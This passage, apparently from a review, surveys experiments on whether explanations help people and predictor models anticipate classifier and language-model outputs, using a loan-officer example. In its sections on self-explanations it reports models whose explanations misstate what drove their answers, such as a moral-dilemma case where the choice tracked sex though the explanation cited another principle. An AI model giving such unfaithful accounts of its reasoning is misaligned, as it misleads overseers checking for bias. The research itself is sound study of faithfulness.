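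Each method failed for a different reason. The Anchors rule was that the word "bittersweet" made a positive output very likely, but the edit had removed that word, so the rule no longer applied and implied nothing about what would happen instead. LIME gave five words weights below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, so a student who trusted those numbers would have concluded that no change of wording could matter much. The prototype explanation identified no important words. The decision boundary explanation showed an edited sentence that the model classified as negative, but it was hard to tell whether that sentence resembled the one in the question.

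Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to separate what is sufficient for an output from what is necessary. For example, a loan officer who knows that two missed payments and €9,000 of debt are enough for a refusal still does not know whether the applicant would have been approved with one missed payment, because some other feature might also be enough for a refusal.

### What the template leaves unsolved

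Some of the students found it hard to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples when making predictions, and they were not allowed to look back at the examples during the forward test. A low score may therefore mean either that the explanation was useless or that the participant forgot it. Colin and colleagues trained people on only five examples at a time and let them consult a "reservoir" of examples during the test. That seems closer to office work, where a bank officer, for example, can look at old files.

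Colin and colleagues also object to the order of the steps. Everyone in Hase and Bansal's experiment worked first without explanations and then with them. By the second round the students had studied the examples twice and were seeing the test items again, so part of any gain could come from practice. Nobody went through the same steps twice without explanations, so Hase and Bansal's view that their design rules out practice, and that any improvement is due to the explanations, is too strong.

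The practice effect could be large. In one of Colin and colleagues' experiments, people learned to predict how a model would sort photographs of leaves into two plant families. A group that never saw an explanation improved from 70 to 79 per cent over three sessions. This group received new examples each time, which Hase and Bansal's students did not, so the comparison is rough. But the nine-point rise is about as large as either of the two significant gains in the table.

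Colin and colleagues address this by giving each participant only one condition and comparing separate groups. They added a group that saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, to check whether seeing any heatmap makes people pay closer attention. It did not seem to, since in two of the three experiments that group predicted slightly worse than people who saw no heatmap. They also stopped showing the true answers during training, arguing that these serve no purpose and can bias people. A tester who prefers the before-and-after format could instead have a second group repeat all the steps without explanations, and subtract that group's gain from the main group's.

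A group that guesses badly by chance in the first round will probably do better in the second, whatever happens in between. This effect, called regression to the mean, can be mistaken for a real improvement. Hase and Bansal checked for it and found that their largest gains all came from groups whose first-round accuracy was above average or, in one case, at most 1.15 points below, so bad luck in the first round is an unlikely explanation.

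The altered inputs can also be unrealistic, like a review containing the phrase "vibrant with devoid events". Random edits to a loan file could similarly produce a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Hase and Bansal defend such inputs because the model will still respond to them, and they wanted to assess all of its possible behaviour. That aim is reasonable for a developer looking for faults, but an overseer's time is better spent on applicants who might exist. A bank could draw its altered files from pairs of real applicants who differ in only a few respects. Researchers now have much the same dispute about language models.

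### How many answers a five-point gain needs

A gain of five percentage points would mean that an officer correctly predicts one more decision in twenty, an improvement many providers would be happy to advertise. Researchers usually design experiments to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, if it exists, at the 5 per cent significance level. There are three ways to estimate how many answers this requires, and they give rather different results.

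The simplest treats every answer as independent and counts only the items on which a person's answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, explain this method, known as McNemar's test, for comparing two language models on the same questions. It applies equally well to one person before and after an explanation. If *d* is the share of items on which correctness changes and *g* is the gain, the number of items is roughly

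*n* = (1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *g*²))² / *g*²

Suppose explanations turn 12.5 per cent of answers from wrong to right and 7.5 per cent from right to wrong. Then *d*, the share of items on which correctness changes, is 0.20, and *g*, the net gain, is 0.05. The formula gives about 630 items, each answered twice. If correctness changes on 40 per cent of items and the net gain is still five points, the test needs about 1,250 items.

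These figures are too low because answers are not independent. Some people predict better than others, and some items are harder. Hase and Bansal allowed for both by repeatedly resampling the students and the items to calculate their confidence intervals, so their intervals are a better guide. To detect a five-point gain with 80 per cent probability, an experiment needs an interval that extends no more than 3.5 points either side of the estimate. For LIME on personal records, it extended 8.8 points, about two and a half times that limit. Because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the experiment would need 6.4 times as many responses, or about 1,100 instead of 179. The combination with the widest interval, decision boundary explanations of film reviews, would need about 3,300. Covering all ten combinations of method and dataset would take nearly 19,000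 responses, between eight and nine times as many as Hase and Bansal collected.

Using separate groups avoids the practice effect but requires still more people, since nobody serves as their own comparison. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group with 20 test items each, and calculated that this would detect a difference of 8.6 points in the expected direction. Under the same assumptions, detecting a five-point difference would require about 150 people, or 3,000 answers, per group. They had assumed that individual scores would have a standard deviation of 17 points, but it was 24 in the group with fully accurate explanations. If both groups varied that much, detecting a five-point difference would require about 280 people per group.

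| Design | Needed to detect a five-point gain |
|--|--|
| Same people before and after, answers treated as independent | 630 to 1,250 items, each answered twice |
| Same people before and after, with the variation Hase and Bansal observed | 1,100 to 3,300 responses per method and dataset |
| Separate groups, on Baer and colleagues' assumptions | 150 people per group, or 3,000 answers |

A tester can't reach these totals by having many people answer the same few questions. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, point out that when an experiment has too few items, the number of participants it needs can grow without limit, and vice versa. Their rule of thumb is 40 participants and 40 items, or 1,600 observations, per condition, although they derived it from reaction times, not from right and wrong answers. In the chocolate-bar experiment,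 for example, the 78 people in one group became 3.4 points worse after seeing explanations, a larger drop than chance differences between people would easily explain. But they all judged the same ten reviews, and ten other reviews might have produced a rise.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect, as Card and colleagues describe in detail. When an experiment has little chance of detecting an effect, its result will be significant only if luck makes the effect look larger than it is. Suppose LIME's true gain on personal records was five points. An experiment with an interval as wide as Hase and Bansal's would find a significant gain only about one time in five, and those significant gains would average about 11 points, almost exactly what Hase and Bansal reported. The true gain may not have been five points, but anyone who plans a new test should expect less than 11.

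Few researchers in the field do such calculations beforehand. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 studies of explanations with human participants published between 2012 and 2022. In 88 per cent of them, the researchers did not justify their sample size. In 111 of the 126 purely quantitative studies, they reported no power calculation.

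These numbers are all averages over many people, and they can mislead about individuals. With fully accurate explanations, Baer and colleagues' participants predicted 69 per cent of outputs correctly, but the scores fell into two clusters, one for people who had worked out the pattern and one for people who were close to guessing. A provider might reasonably use the average to compare two designs for the officer's screen, but the bank has to know which cluster its own officer belongs to. If she predicts 70 per cent of 32 decisions correctly, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 86 per cent. To measure it to within five points, the bank would need her predictions on more than 300 files.

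## Whether explanations help people predict models

In most experiments, explanations have done little to help people predict what a classifier will do. (A classifier sorts inputs into categories, as the bank's model sorts applicants into approvals and refusals.) In one of the exceptions, the best kind of heatmap raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points on photographs of huskies and wolves, but it didn't help with photographs of foxes.

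### Opposite answers in 2018

An early encouraging result came from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which argued that weights mislead people about new cases. LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in a review that calls a film "not bad", so a reader might expect "not" to count in favour of a film described as "not good". A rule avoids this problem by covering the whole combination, such as "if 'not' and 'bad' both appear, the model will almost certainly answer 'positive'". For a model of loans from the website Lending Club, one rule was that a credit score of 649 or below leads to the output "bad loan", which a loan officer could apply quickly.

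In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who saw rules from Anchors predicted the model with less effort and higher precision than people who saw weights or no explanation. But precision counts only the cases where a person feels able to predict, so someone can score high by applying one narrow rule. The researchers also did not balance the model's right and wrong outputs. Hase and Bansal fixed both problems and found no significant gain from Anchors.

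Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their model answered questions about photographs, such as "What color is the umbrella?" Each of their 280 crowd workers saw one question paired with 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer out of 1,000 possible ones.

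The workers saw one of three explanations: a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), a heatmap of the photograph and the question, or a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a method that traces an output back to regions of the image. None made a significant difference, whether workers saw them during practice, during the test or both.

Feedback worked much better. When workers saw the model's answer after each practice item, their accuracy at predicting its exact answer rose from 21 to 51 per cent. Always guessing the model's most common answer to each question would have scored only 31 per cent, so the workers had learned more than which answers it gave most often. Their accuracy at predicting whether the model would be right rose from 63 to 76 per cent.

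A small neural network that used all 1,000 of the model's confidence values predicted the model's successes and failures with 81 per cent accuracy. A network that used only the top five values, as shown in the workers' bar chart, was 61 per cent accurate, barely better than the 58 per cent from always predicting success. At least one of the explanations, the bar chart, therefore failed because it left out most of the useful information. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried the task themselves and found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

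### Heatmaps on photographs

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each one, participants could study 12 similar photographs and the network's results on them. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps on those examples. The participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7 per cent of outputs correctly, against 55.1 per cent for the others (*p* = .045), a difference of less than one correct prediction over the 14 photographs. The heatmaps did not make people more confident.

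Participants were much better at predicting the network's correct detections than its mistakes. Across all conditions, they predicted 79 per cent of its correct detections, 47 per cent of the cases in which it reported an animal that was not there, and 37 per cent of those in which it missed one. They expected the network to be right on 67 per cent of the photographs, but it was right on only 43 per cent. The network reported an animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so a participant who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent, well above the average of either group.

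Colin and colleagues ran three experiments that showed how much the choice of photographs matters. Each had about 240 crowd workers, in groups of roughly 30, and compared six kinds of heatmap against giving no explanation. Participants studied five images, then predicted the model's output on seven new ones without heatmaps, and repeated this twice.

In the first experiment, a network separated huskies from wolves by looking at the background, such as snow or grass. Over the three sessions, participants averaged 62 per cent accuracy without heatmaps and 82 per cent with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The other five kinds of heatmap raised accuracy by 4 to 13 points. In the second experiment, on leaves, the best heatmaps raised accuracy from 75 to 85 per cent. The third experiment used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the network had misclassified. Participants averaged 60 per cent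 without heatmaps and between 54 and 60 per cent with them.

### Questioning the model

If feedback helps as much as Chandrasekaran and colleagues found, people should learn even more by trying out their own inputs. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) let 173 crowd workers do this with two models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a logistic regression with a weight for each word, and the other was built on BERT, an early language model. Both models were right almost 90 per cent of the time, while people are right only about 60 per cent of the time, so participants could not predict the models well just by judging the reviews themselves.

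Participants first guessed the model's output on a review. They were then shown the output, the model's confidence and, in most groups, highlighting on the words that had influenced the model. Next, they edited the review, without changing the experience it described, to lower the model's confidence. The output and the highlighting updated as they typed. A test review without highlighting followed every two practice reviews. In 90 minutes, a typical participant saw the model's output on about 225 versions of 30 reviews.

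Even so, they hardly learned to predict the simpler model. They guessed 53.1 per cent of its outputs correctly without explanations and 54.5 per cent with the true word weights. For BERT, they guessed 57.1 per cent correctly without explanations and between 55.7 and 60.5 per cent with four kinds of explanation. None of the differences was significant.

The editing task gave a different result. One group saw highlighting from a simple model that imitated BERT, along with the 20 words that counted most towards each verdict. In the test reviews, this group changed BERT's verdict 32 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for people without explanations, but it was no better at predicting BERT. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn and use a few associations without understanding how all the factors combine, just as the loan officer can know which way each factor pushes the score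 without being able to work out the total.

### Experiments from 2026

Later researchers have mostly asked which explanations help, and when, rather than whether explanations help at all. Baer and colleagues varied how accurately their heatmaps marked the peak or valley that determined a curve's class. Participants predicted 69 per cent of outputs correctly with exact heatmaps and 62.5 per cent when only 85 per cent of the marked area was right, a drop that could be due to chance. When 70 per cent of the area was right, they predicted 54 per cent of outputs correctly, little better than guessing, and they did about the same when 55 per cent was right. Nobody in those last two groups scored above 75 per cent. The study had no group without heatmaps.

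This result is discouraging for real heatmaps, because people usually can't tell how accurate they are. It also suggests that a provider gains little by slightly improving a poor heatmap.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) is closer to the bank's situation because its models used tables of features. In the experiment, 340 participants made 27,600 predictions about two small neural networks. One rated wines from six chemical measurements, and the other classified mushrooms from six physical traits. Participants saw explanations in the form of weights, a decision tree or both. Weights helped most with the wines, and the tree helped most with the mushrooms. Participants also found the tree harder to apply from memory than with the diagram in front of them, which was not true of the weights.

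*Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) studied people who must understand two related models, such as one for the risk of heart disease and one for diabetes. These models output numbers instead of categories. People understood the second model best when the explanation showed how its weights differed from those of the first, although this took more mental effort. The same approach might help a loan officer who works with one model for personal loans and another for mortgages.

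### The gains side by side

The table leaves out Ribeiro and colleagues, whose measure covers only the cases people felt able to predict. The figures for Colin and colleagues are averages over three sessions.

| Study | Participants | Predicted output | Comparison | Change in accuracy (points) |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | 280 | Answers about photographs | Three explanations, against none | No significant change |
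| Alqaraawi and colleagues | 64 | Detection of cats and horses | Heatmaps on examples, against none | +5.6 |
| Arora and colleagues | 173 in all | Hotel reviews, logistic regression | Word weights, against none | +1.4 |
| Arora and colleagues | | Hotel reviews, BERT | Four explanations, against none | −1.4 to +3.4 |
| Colin and colleagues | 242 | Huskies and wolves | Six heatmaps, against none | +4 to +21 |
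| Colin and colleagues | 240 | Leaves | Six heatmaps, against none | +4 to +10 |
| Colin and colleagues | 241 | Foxes | Six heatmaps, against none | −6 to 0 |
| Novoa-Paradela and colleagues | 241 | Relevance of product reviews | Three explanations, before and after | −3.4 to +0.4 |
| Baer and colleagues | 200 | Class of a curve | Fully accurate heatmaps, against 55 per cent accurate | +16.5 |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | 340 | Wines and mushrooms | Weights, rules or both | Weights best for wines, rules for mushrooms |

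### Tables, text and images

The type of data may partly explain whether explanations help, but it can't be the whole answer. Hase and Bansal's one significant gain for LIME came from personal records, and text has produced no clear gain in any of these experiments. With photographs, however, Colin and colleagues found both a very large gain and no gain. The bank could be fairly confident about its list of factors if explanations worked for tables and failed for text and images.

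The experiment with wines and mushrooms suggests that explanations help more when their form fits the pattern the model has learned. The wine data were roughly linear, meaning that each measurement pushed the rating steadily up or down, and a list of weights describes that well. The mushroom data were less linear, which suits a tree of rules. If the bank's model counts missed payments heavily only when the debt is also high, a rule would probably help the officer more than a single weight for missed payments.

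This would also explain why researchers disagree about which explanations work best. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) add that the best explanation depends on what people are asked to predict. They simulated users and then checked the results with real people. Faithfulness mattered for predicting the output on a new input. Robustness, which roughly means that explanations stay similar for similar inputs, mattered more for predicting the effect of a change. A provider who tests only one of these tasks may choose the wrong explanation for the other.

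### Too easy or too hard

Explanations can't add much when people already predict well, as they did in Novoa-Paradela and colleagues' experiment with a classifier of chocolate bar reviews. One group saw explanations from GPT-3, a language model that was given only the review and the classifier's output and made up plausible reasons. Another group saw the words that most influenced the classifier, according to a method called SHAP. Neither kind of explanation seems to have affected predictions much, though participants ranked GPT-3's reasons as more useful than SHAP's words.

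The hotel review task may instead have been too hard. Fake reviews differ from genuine ones in many small ways, and nobody can memorise hundreds of word weights in an hour and a half.

However, difficulty alone does not explain the other results. Without heatmaps, people predicted the husky model and the fox model about equally well, at 62 and 60 per cent, yet heatmaps helped with only one of them. The workers in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study also had plenty of room to improve, since feedback made their predictions better.

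Testers can partly control how hard the task is by choosing which cases to show. In pilot studies, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that people could barely predict the network's output on photographs that scored near its cut-off, but could do so easily when the score was far above it. They used photographs between these extremes because they expected explanations to help most there. A provider could select loan applicants in the same way and report a gain that would shrink on the bank's usual mix of applicants.

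### Knowing where but not what

A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not what about that part mattered. Colin and colleagues think this is why heatmaps didn't help people with the fox images. When a heatmap highlights the snow behind a husky, people can easily tell that the model is using the snow, but when it highlights a fox's ear, they can't tell whether the ear's length, shape or colour made the difference.

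They tested the idea by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions, the less the heatmaps helped, and the foxes' regions were the most similar. The heatmaps' complexity and faithfulness did not explain the failure. The evidence is only a correlation across three sets of images, so something else about the foxes could be responsible. But the idea also fits Baer and colleagues' experiment, in which the most accurate heatmaps marked the right place without showing whether to look for a peak or a valley. Of the 51 people who saw them, only 14 could then name the feature that determined the class, while 31 named something else, such as the curve's overall trend.

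Heatmaps are also poor at showing that something is missing. When Alqaraawi and colleagues' network failed to detect a cat, its heatmap was usually almost empty. Participants could not see what the network would have needed to detect the cat, which may be one reason they were so bad at predicting these failures.

Hase and Bansal suggest a closely related account, that explanations show what was sufficient for an output but not what was necessary. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this point for Anchors, because a person has too little information to predict the output when a rule does not apply.

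But complete information isn't enough either. Bin Rawshan and colleagues showed participants a decision tree with every threshold, including the ones that would flip the output. Participants were still worse at changing a feature to get a different output than at predicting the output. The researchers attribute this to the effort of reasoning backwards. It would probably help the loan officer to see a counterfactual example, such as the same applicant with one fewer missed payment and the model's new decision.

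### Chance and faulty designs

Some of the disappointing results may be false negatives. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the most promising explanation of BERT raised prediction accuracy by an estimated 3.4 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.0 to +8.8. That interval is compatible with no effect, but also with a gain of five points or more. Small groups are common. *CRAFT* (2022), which explains images through visual concepts, reports a version of Colin and colleagues' test with only 22 to 32 people per group, each of whom made predictions for seven images.

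Chance can also produce positive results. The gain that Alqaraawi and colleagues report has a confidence interval from roughly 0 to 11 points, and it would not have been statistically significant if a few answers had been different. Low power is a less convincing explanation for the results of the fox experiment, where none of the six kinds of heatmap did noticeably better than no heatmap and four did worse by three points or more.

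Some of the positive results come from design faults, such as the skipped items in the Anchors experiment and the leaked outputs in the 2025 study of text explanations. But Colin and colleagues avoided both faults, used separate groups and still found gains of up to 21 points, so faulty design doesn't explain every positive result. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no benefit even when they showed some workers explanations of the test items themselves, which should have made the task easier.

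### Who takes the test

Of the possible reasons, expertise has the least evidence. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, participants with a technical background gained 5.6 points, but there was no lay group for comparison. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues broke down their results by field. After seeing explanations, the 33 participants from the natural sciences improved by 4.5 points, while the 87 from engineering and architecture got 2.4 points worse. If technical training were the reason, the engineers should have improved too. The scientists' gain could also be chance, since its confidence interval just includes zero and one high figure among half a dozen groups is not surprising.

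Researchers have mostly tried to keep another kind of expertise, knowledge of the subject, out of these experiments. Arora and colleagues chose fake reviews because people are bad at spotting them, and Colin and colleagues chose leaves that lay people cannot tell apart. An experienced loan officer might understand a list of factors faster than a crowd worker, or she might skip the list and predict whatever she would have decided herself. None of these experiments asked professionals to predict a model they use in their own work, so the bank can learn little from them about which she would do.

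## Language models that explain themselves, and AI standing in for the human test-taker

In most of these experiments, a separate method such as LIME or Grad-CAM produced the explanation, but a language model can write its own. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads each file and writes, "I recommend refusal because two missed payments in a year suggest that the applicant cannot manage more debt." This seems to imply that the model would also recommend refusing other applicants with two missed payments in a year, and a tester can check whether it does.

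In 2023, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* turned this idea into a counterfactual prediction test. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly. The explanation passes if the model gives that answer, even though penguins can't fly.

GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. But when the researchers asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, yet it misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

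For each explanation, a language model wrote about ten follow-up questions. Crowd workers then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. The researchers called an explanation precise if the answers from the model that gave it matched the implied ones. A precise explanation can imply answers to very few questions, so the researchers also measured how varied those questions were.

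Precision was about 80 per cent for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise. Precision was similar whether the model reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards. Nobody made predictions without explanations, so we cannot tell how much the explanations helped.

### What 28 people learned from GPT-4

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without the model's explanation. The 28 volunteers were students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. Most used language models often, but only two knew explainable AI in depth. In the first round, they saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In the second round, they also saw GPT-4's explanation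 of its first answer. They had to choose yes or no every time and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or one more correct prediction in fifty. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped, but the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The volunteers made about 700 predictions in each round. Reliably detecting a two-point gain would take about 3,900 per round, if explanations change whether a prediction is correct in one case out of five. Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so practice may also have contributed to the increases in accuracy and confidence. Explanations that make people this much more confident should also make them more accurate, but there is little sign that these did.

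Accuracy depended far more on the kind of follow-up question than on the explanation:

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|--|--|--|
| Changes a word of degree ("all birds" to "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key word with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
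| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Reverses an assumption ("if there were no king...") | 36% | 40% |

When the follow-up reversed an assumption, people's predictions were less accurate than chance. In one example, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. It explained that Oscars differ from pins in shape and weight, that they are awards, not targets, and that the game would probably damage them. The follow-up asked about Oscars modified to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. A reader can't tell from the explanation whether this modification would be enough to change GPT-4's answer.

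The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. They did best when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up. In other cases, a persuasive detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would consider police officers' work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. The comparison sounded relevant but did not determine GPT-4's answer. A loan officer could make the same mistake by expecting a model to count renting against applicants because its explanation for one refusal mentioned in passing that the applicant rents a flat.

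### Why the predictor models seemed to gain more

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of test to two predictor models. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 15 points for the stronger one, GPT-4.1, compared with two points for the human volunteers.

Much of this difference comes from the scoring. A predictor model could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose. With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 54 to 70 per cent, mainly because it guessed more often. It guessed on 64 per cent of the follow-ups without explanations and 81 per cent with them, while the share of its guesses that were correct rose only from 84 to 86 per cent. If it had tossed a coin each time it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 72 to 79 per cent, a gain of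 seven points instead of 16. That is still more than the volunteers' gain, but the pattern is similar because the explanations did little to make GPT-4.1's guesses more accurate.

The predictor models also often disagreed with the people they were meant to replace. On the follow-ups that both had answered, the weaker model matched the volunteers' predictions about 60 per cent of the time and the stronger one about 57 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

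The 2023 results were much more encouraging. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On general-knowledge questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and the crowd workers, and 0.50 between the workers themselves. By comparison, 60 per cent agreement on yes-or-no questions corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.2, if both sides answer "yes" half the time.

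The instructions probably explain part of the difference. The crowd workers in 2023 had passed an exam and were told to work out what the explanation logically implied, using their own knowledge only to fill gaps. Language models are good at tasks like this. Hong and Roth's volunteers could guess however they liked, and some relied on simple habits, such as expecting the model to repeat its first answer. A loan officer with a pile of files is more like the volunteers than the crowd workers.

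### Eighteen models and a normalised gain

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the strongest evidence in favour of self-written explanations, using only models as predictors. They asked 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to answer yes-or-no questions and explain their answers. Most of the questions were about records in tables, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether a bank customer will respond to a marketing campaign. One of the seven datasets consisted of moral dilemmas.

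The counterfactual test used 7,000 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features, which avoids the unrealistic inputs that random editing can produce. Five predictor models saw each tested model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it.

Mayne and colleagues divide the simulatability gain by the largest gain that was still possible:

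normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, average accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent. The gain of 9.6 points is about 35 per cent of the 27.5 points that were available. The same formula gives a much lower figure for Hong and Roth's volunteers:

(0.634 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614) = 0.020 / 0.386 ≈ 0.05

The explanations gave people about 5 per cent of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues' predictor models gained between 11 and 37 per cent, depending on which model wrote the explanations. The comparison is rough because the volunteers answered general-knowledge questions, while the predictor models mostly worked with tables.

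Unlike Colin and colleagues' ratio, the formula gives a higher score to the same improvement when the starting accuracy is higher. A rise from 60 to 65 per cent is a normalised gain of 12.5 per cent, but a rise from 90 to 95 per cent is a gain of 50 per cent. A provider should therefore report both the starting and final accuracies, so that readers can calculate the gain themselves.

A normalised gain of 100 per cent is usually impossible, because language models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit for two models by asking them each question many times. Someone who always predicted Qwen3-32B's most common answer would achieve a normalised gain of 78 per cent. The gain from the model's explanations was 36 per cent, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100 per cent.

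### Explanations that misled every predictor

In about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on which model wrote the explanation, all five predictor models were wrong after reading it. Very small models had the highest rates, but the rate for leading models was still 6 to 9 per cent. If a loan officer read ninety explanations a day and 7 per cent were this misleading, about six would give the wrong idea of how the model treats a similar applicant.

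In one of these failures, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, although the explanation had not mentioned sex. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way.

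An explanation like this would stop an officer from noticing discrimination, but it does not seem to be typical. In the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used relevant features, and were not deliberately concealing bias. The gains from explanations ranged from 43 per cent for diabetes to 6 per cent for the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of some small models made predictions worse.

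### Learning about the task instead of the model

An explanation can improve predictions without containing anything specific to the model that wrote it. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The normalised gain fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. They see this drop as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained, so most of what the predictor models learned must have been about how a competent model would handle such a case.

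A later comparison by Hong and Roth found a similar pattern. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Seeing the models' step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 points. A template quoting the most influential sentence helped less, reasons the models gave after answering added only three or four points, and single influential words made almost no difference. When GPT-5 mini used a Llama model's reasoning to predict the other two models, its accuracy still rose by about 18 points on average, compared with 24 when it predicted the Llama model itself.

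A model's reasoning can help the predictor with the task itself. In one case, the model was asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would give a date. With the model's reasoning, which noted the mismatch, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The reasoning helped GPT-5 mini read the passage, and any careful reader could have given the same help.

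If a model's explanation points out a debt that a loan officer overlooked, she may predict the model's decision better because she now understands the applicant better. Her improved predictions are therefore weak evidence that she understands the model. The explanation is still useful to her, whoever wrote it.

### Stranger behaviour, and no gain

Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations on behaviour that is harder to anticipate. They searched ordinary conversations with language models for odd responses, and an AI agent then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, a user asked for a light-hearted comedy and the model wrote a story of psychological decline. The phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" caused this. When the agent changed it to "I love being accepted", the model wrote a comedy.

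A predictor model read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the target model's behaviour. It could also use one of three interpretability tools. One answers questions about the target model's internal activity, another describes that activity in prose, and the third lists the active features. None of the tools improved predictions compared with reading the conversation alone. The result was the same for two target models and for predictor models from three companies.

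The tools usually detected both the important phrase and the odd behaviour, but not the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the prose descriptions stated the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases. A loan officer would face the same problem if the screen showed "missed payments" and "refusal" without indicating whether the missed payments had led to the refusal.

The models' own explanations did not help either. Karvonen and colleagues tried them on five predictor models, from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and none improved. They then trained two Qwen models to write explanations like the ones the AI agent had produced. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The explanations confidently named specific edits and were often wrong. Weaker predictors had little accuracy to lose by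 relying on them, because they had learned less from the conversation than the stronger ones had.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that they disagree with Mayne and colleagues because the two teams studied different tasks. Models that classify records in a table have only a few features to mention, whereas almost any phrase in a long conversation might matter. Loan files are more like the tables. However, loan officers most need an explanation when the model does something unexpected, and Karvonen and colleagues selected those cases.

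### Training a model to write for a predictor

A developer can try to improve poor explanations by training the model on the test itself. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for step-by-step reasoning that let a predictor model predict their answers to changed questions.

In one version, the question contained a planted cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the cue had changed the model's answer, the model was supposed to say so in its reasoning, and otherwise it was not supposed to claim that the cue had done so. It could still follow the professor's opinion, as long as it admitted doing so. After training, a combined score for both kinds of case rose by 35 points.

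In another version, a language model wrote more varied changes to the questions, such as asking the same question about something else or turning "most" into "least". The training raised the predictor's accuracy on these by only two points. The success with cues also did not extend to cues that argued against an answer. A provider could therefore advertise a large improvement on planted cues even if its explanations had become hardly more useful in general.

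Training of this kind also makes the predictor model a questionable judge. Hase and Potts rewarded whatever helped one predictor model and did not check whether it also helped people. A model could learn wording that a predictor picks up easily but an officer would skim over. A provider who trains a model this way would need to test it afterwards with people, or at least with predictor models not used in the training.

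### More confidence, from machines

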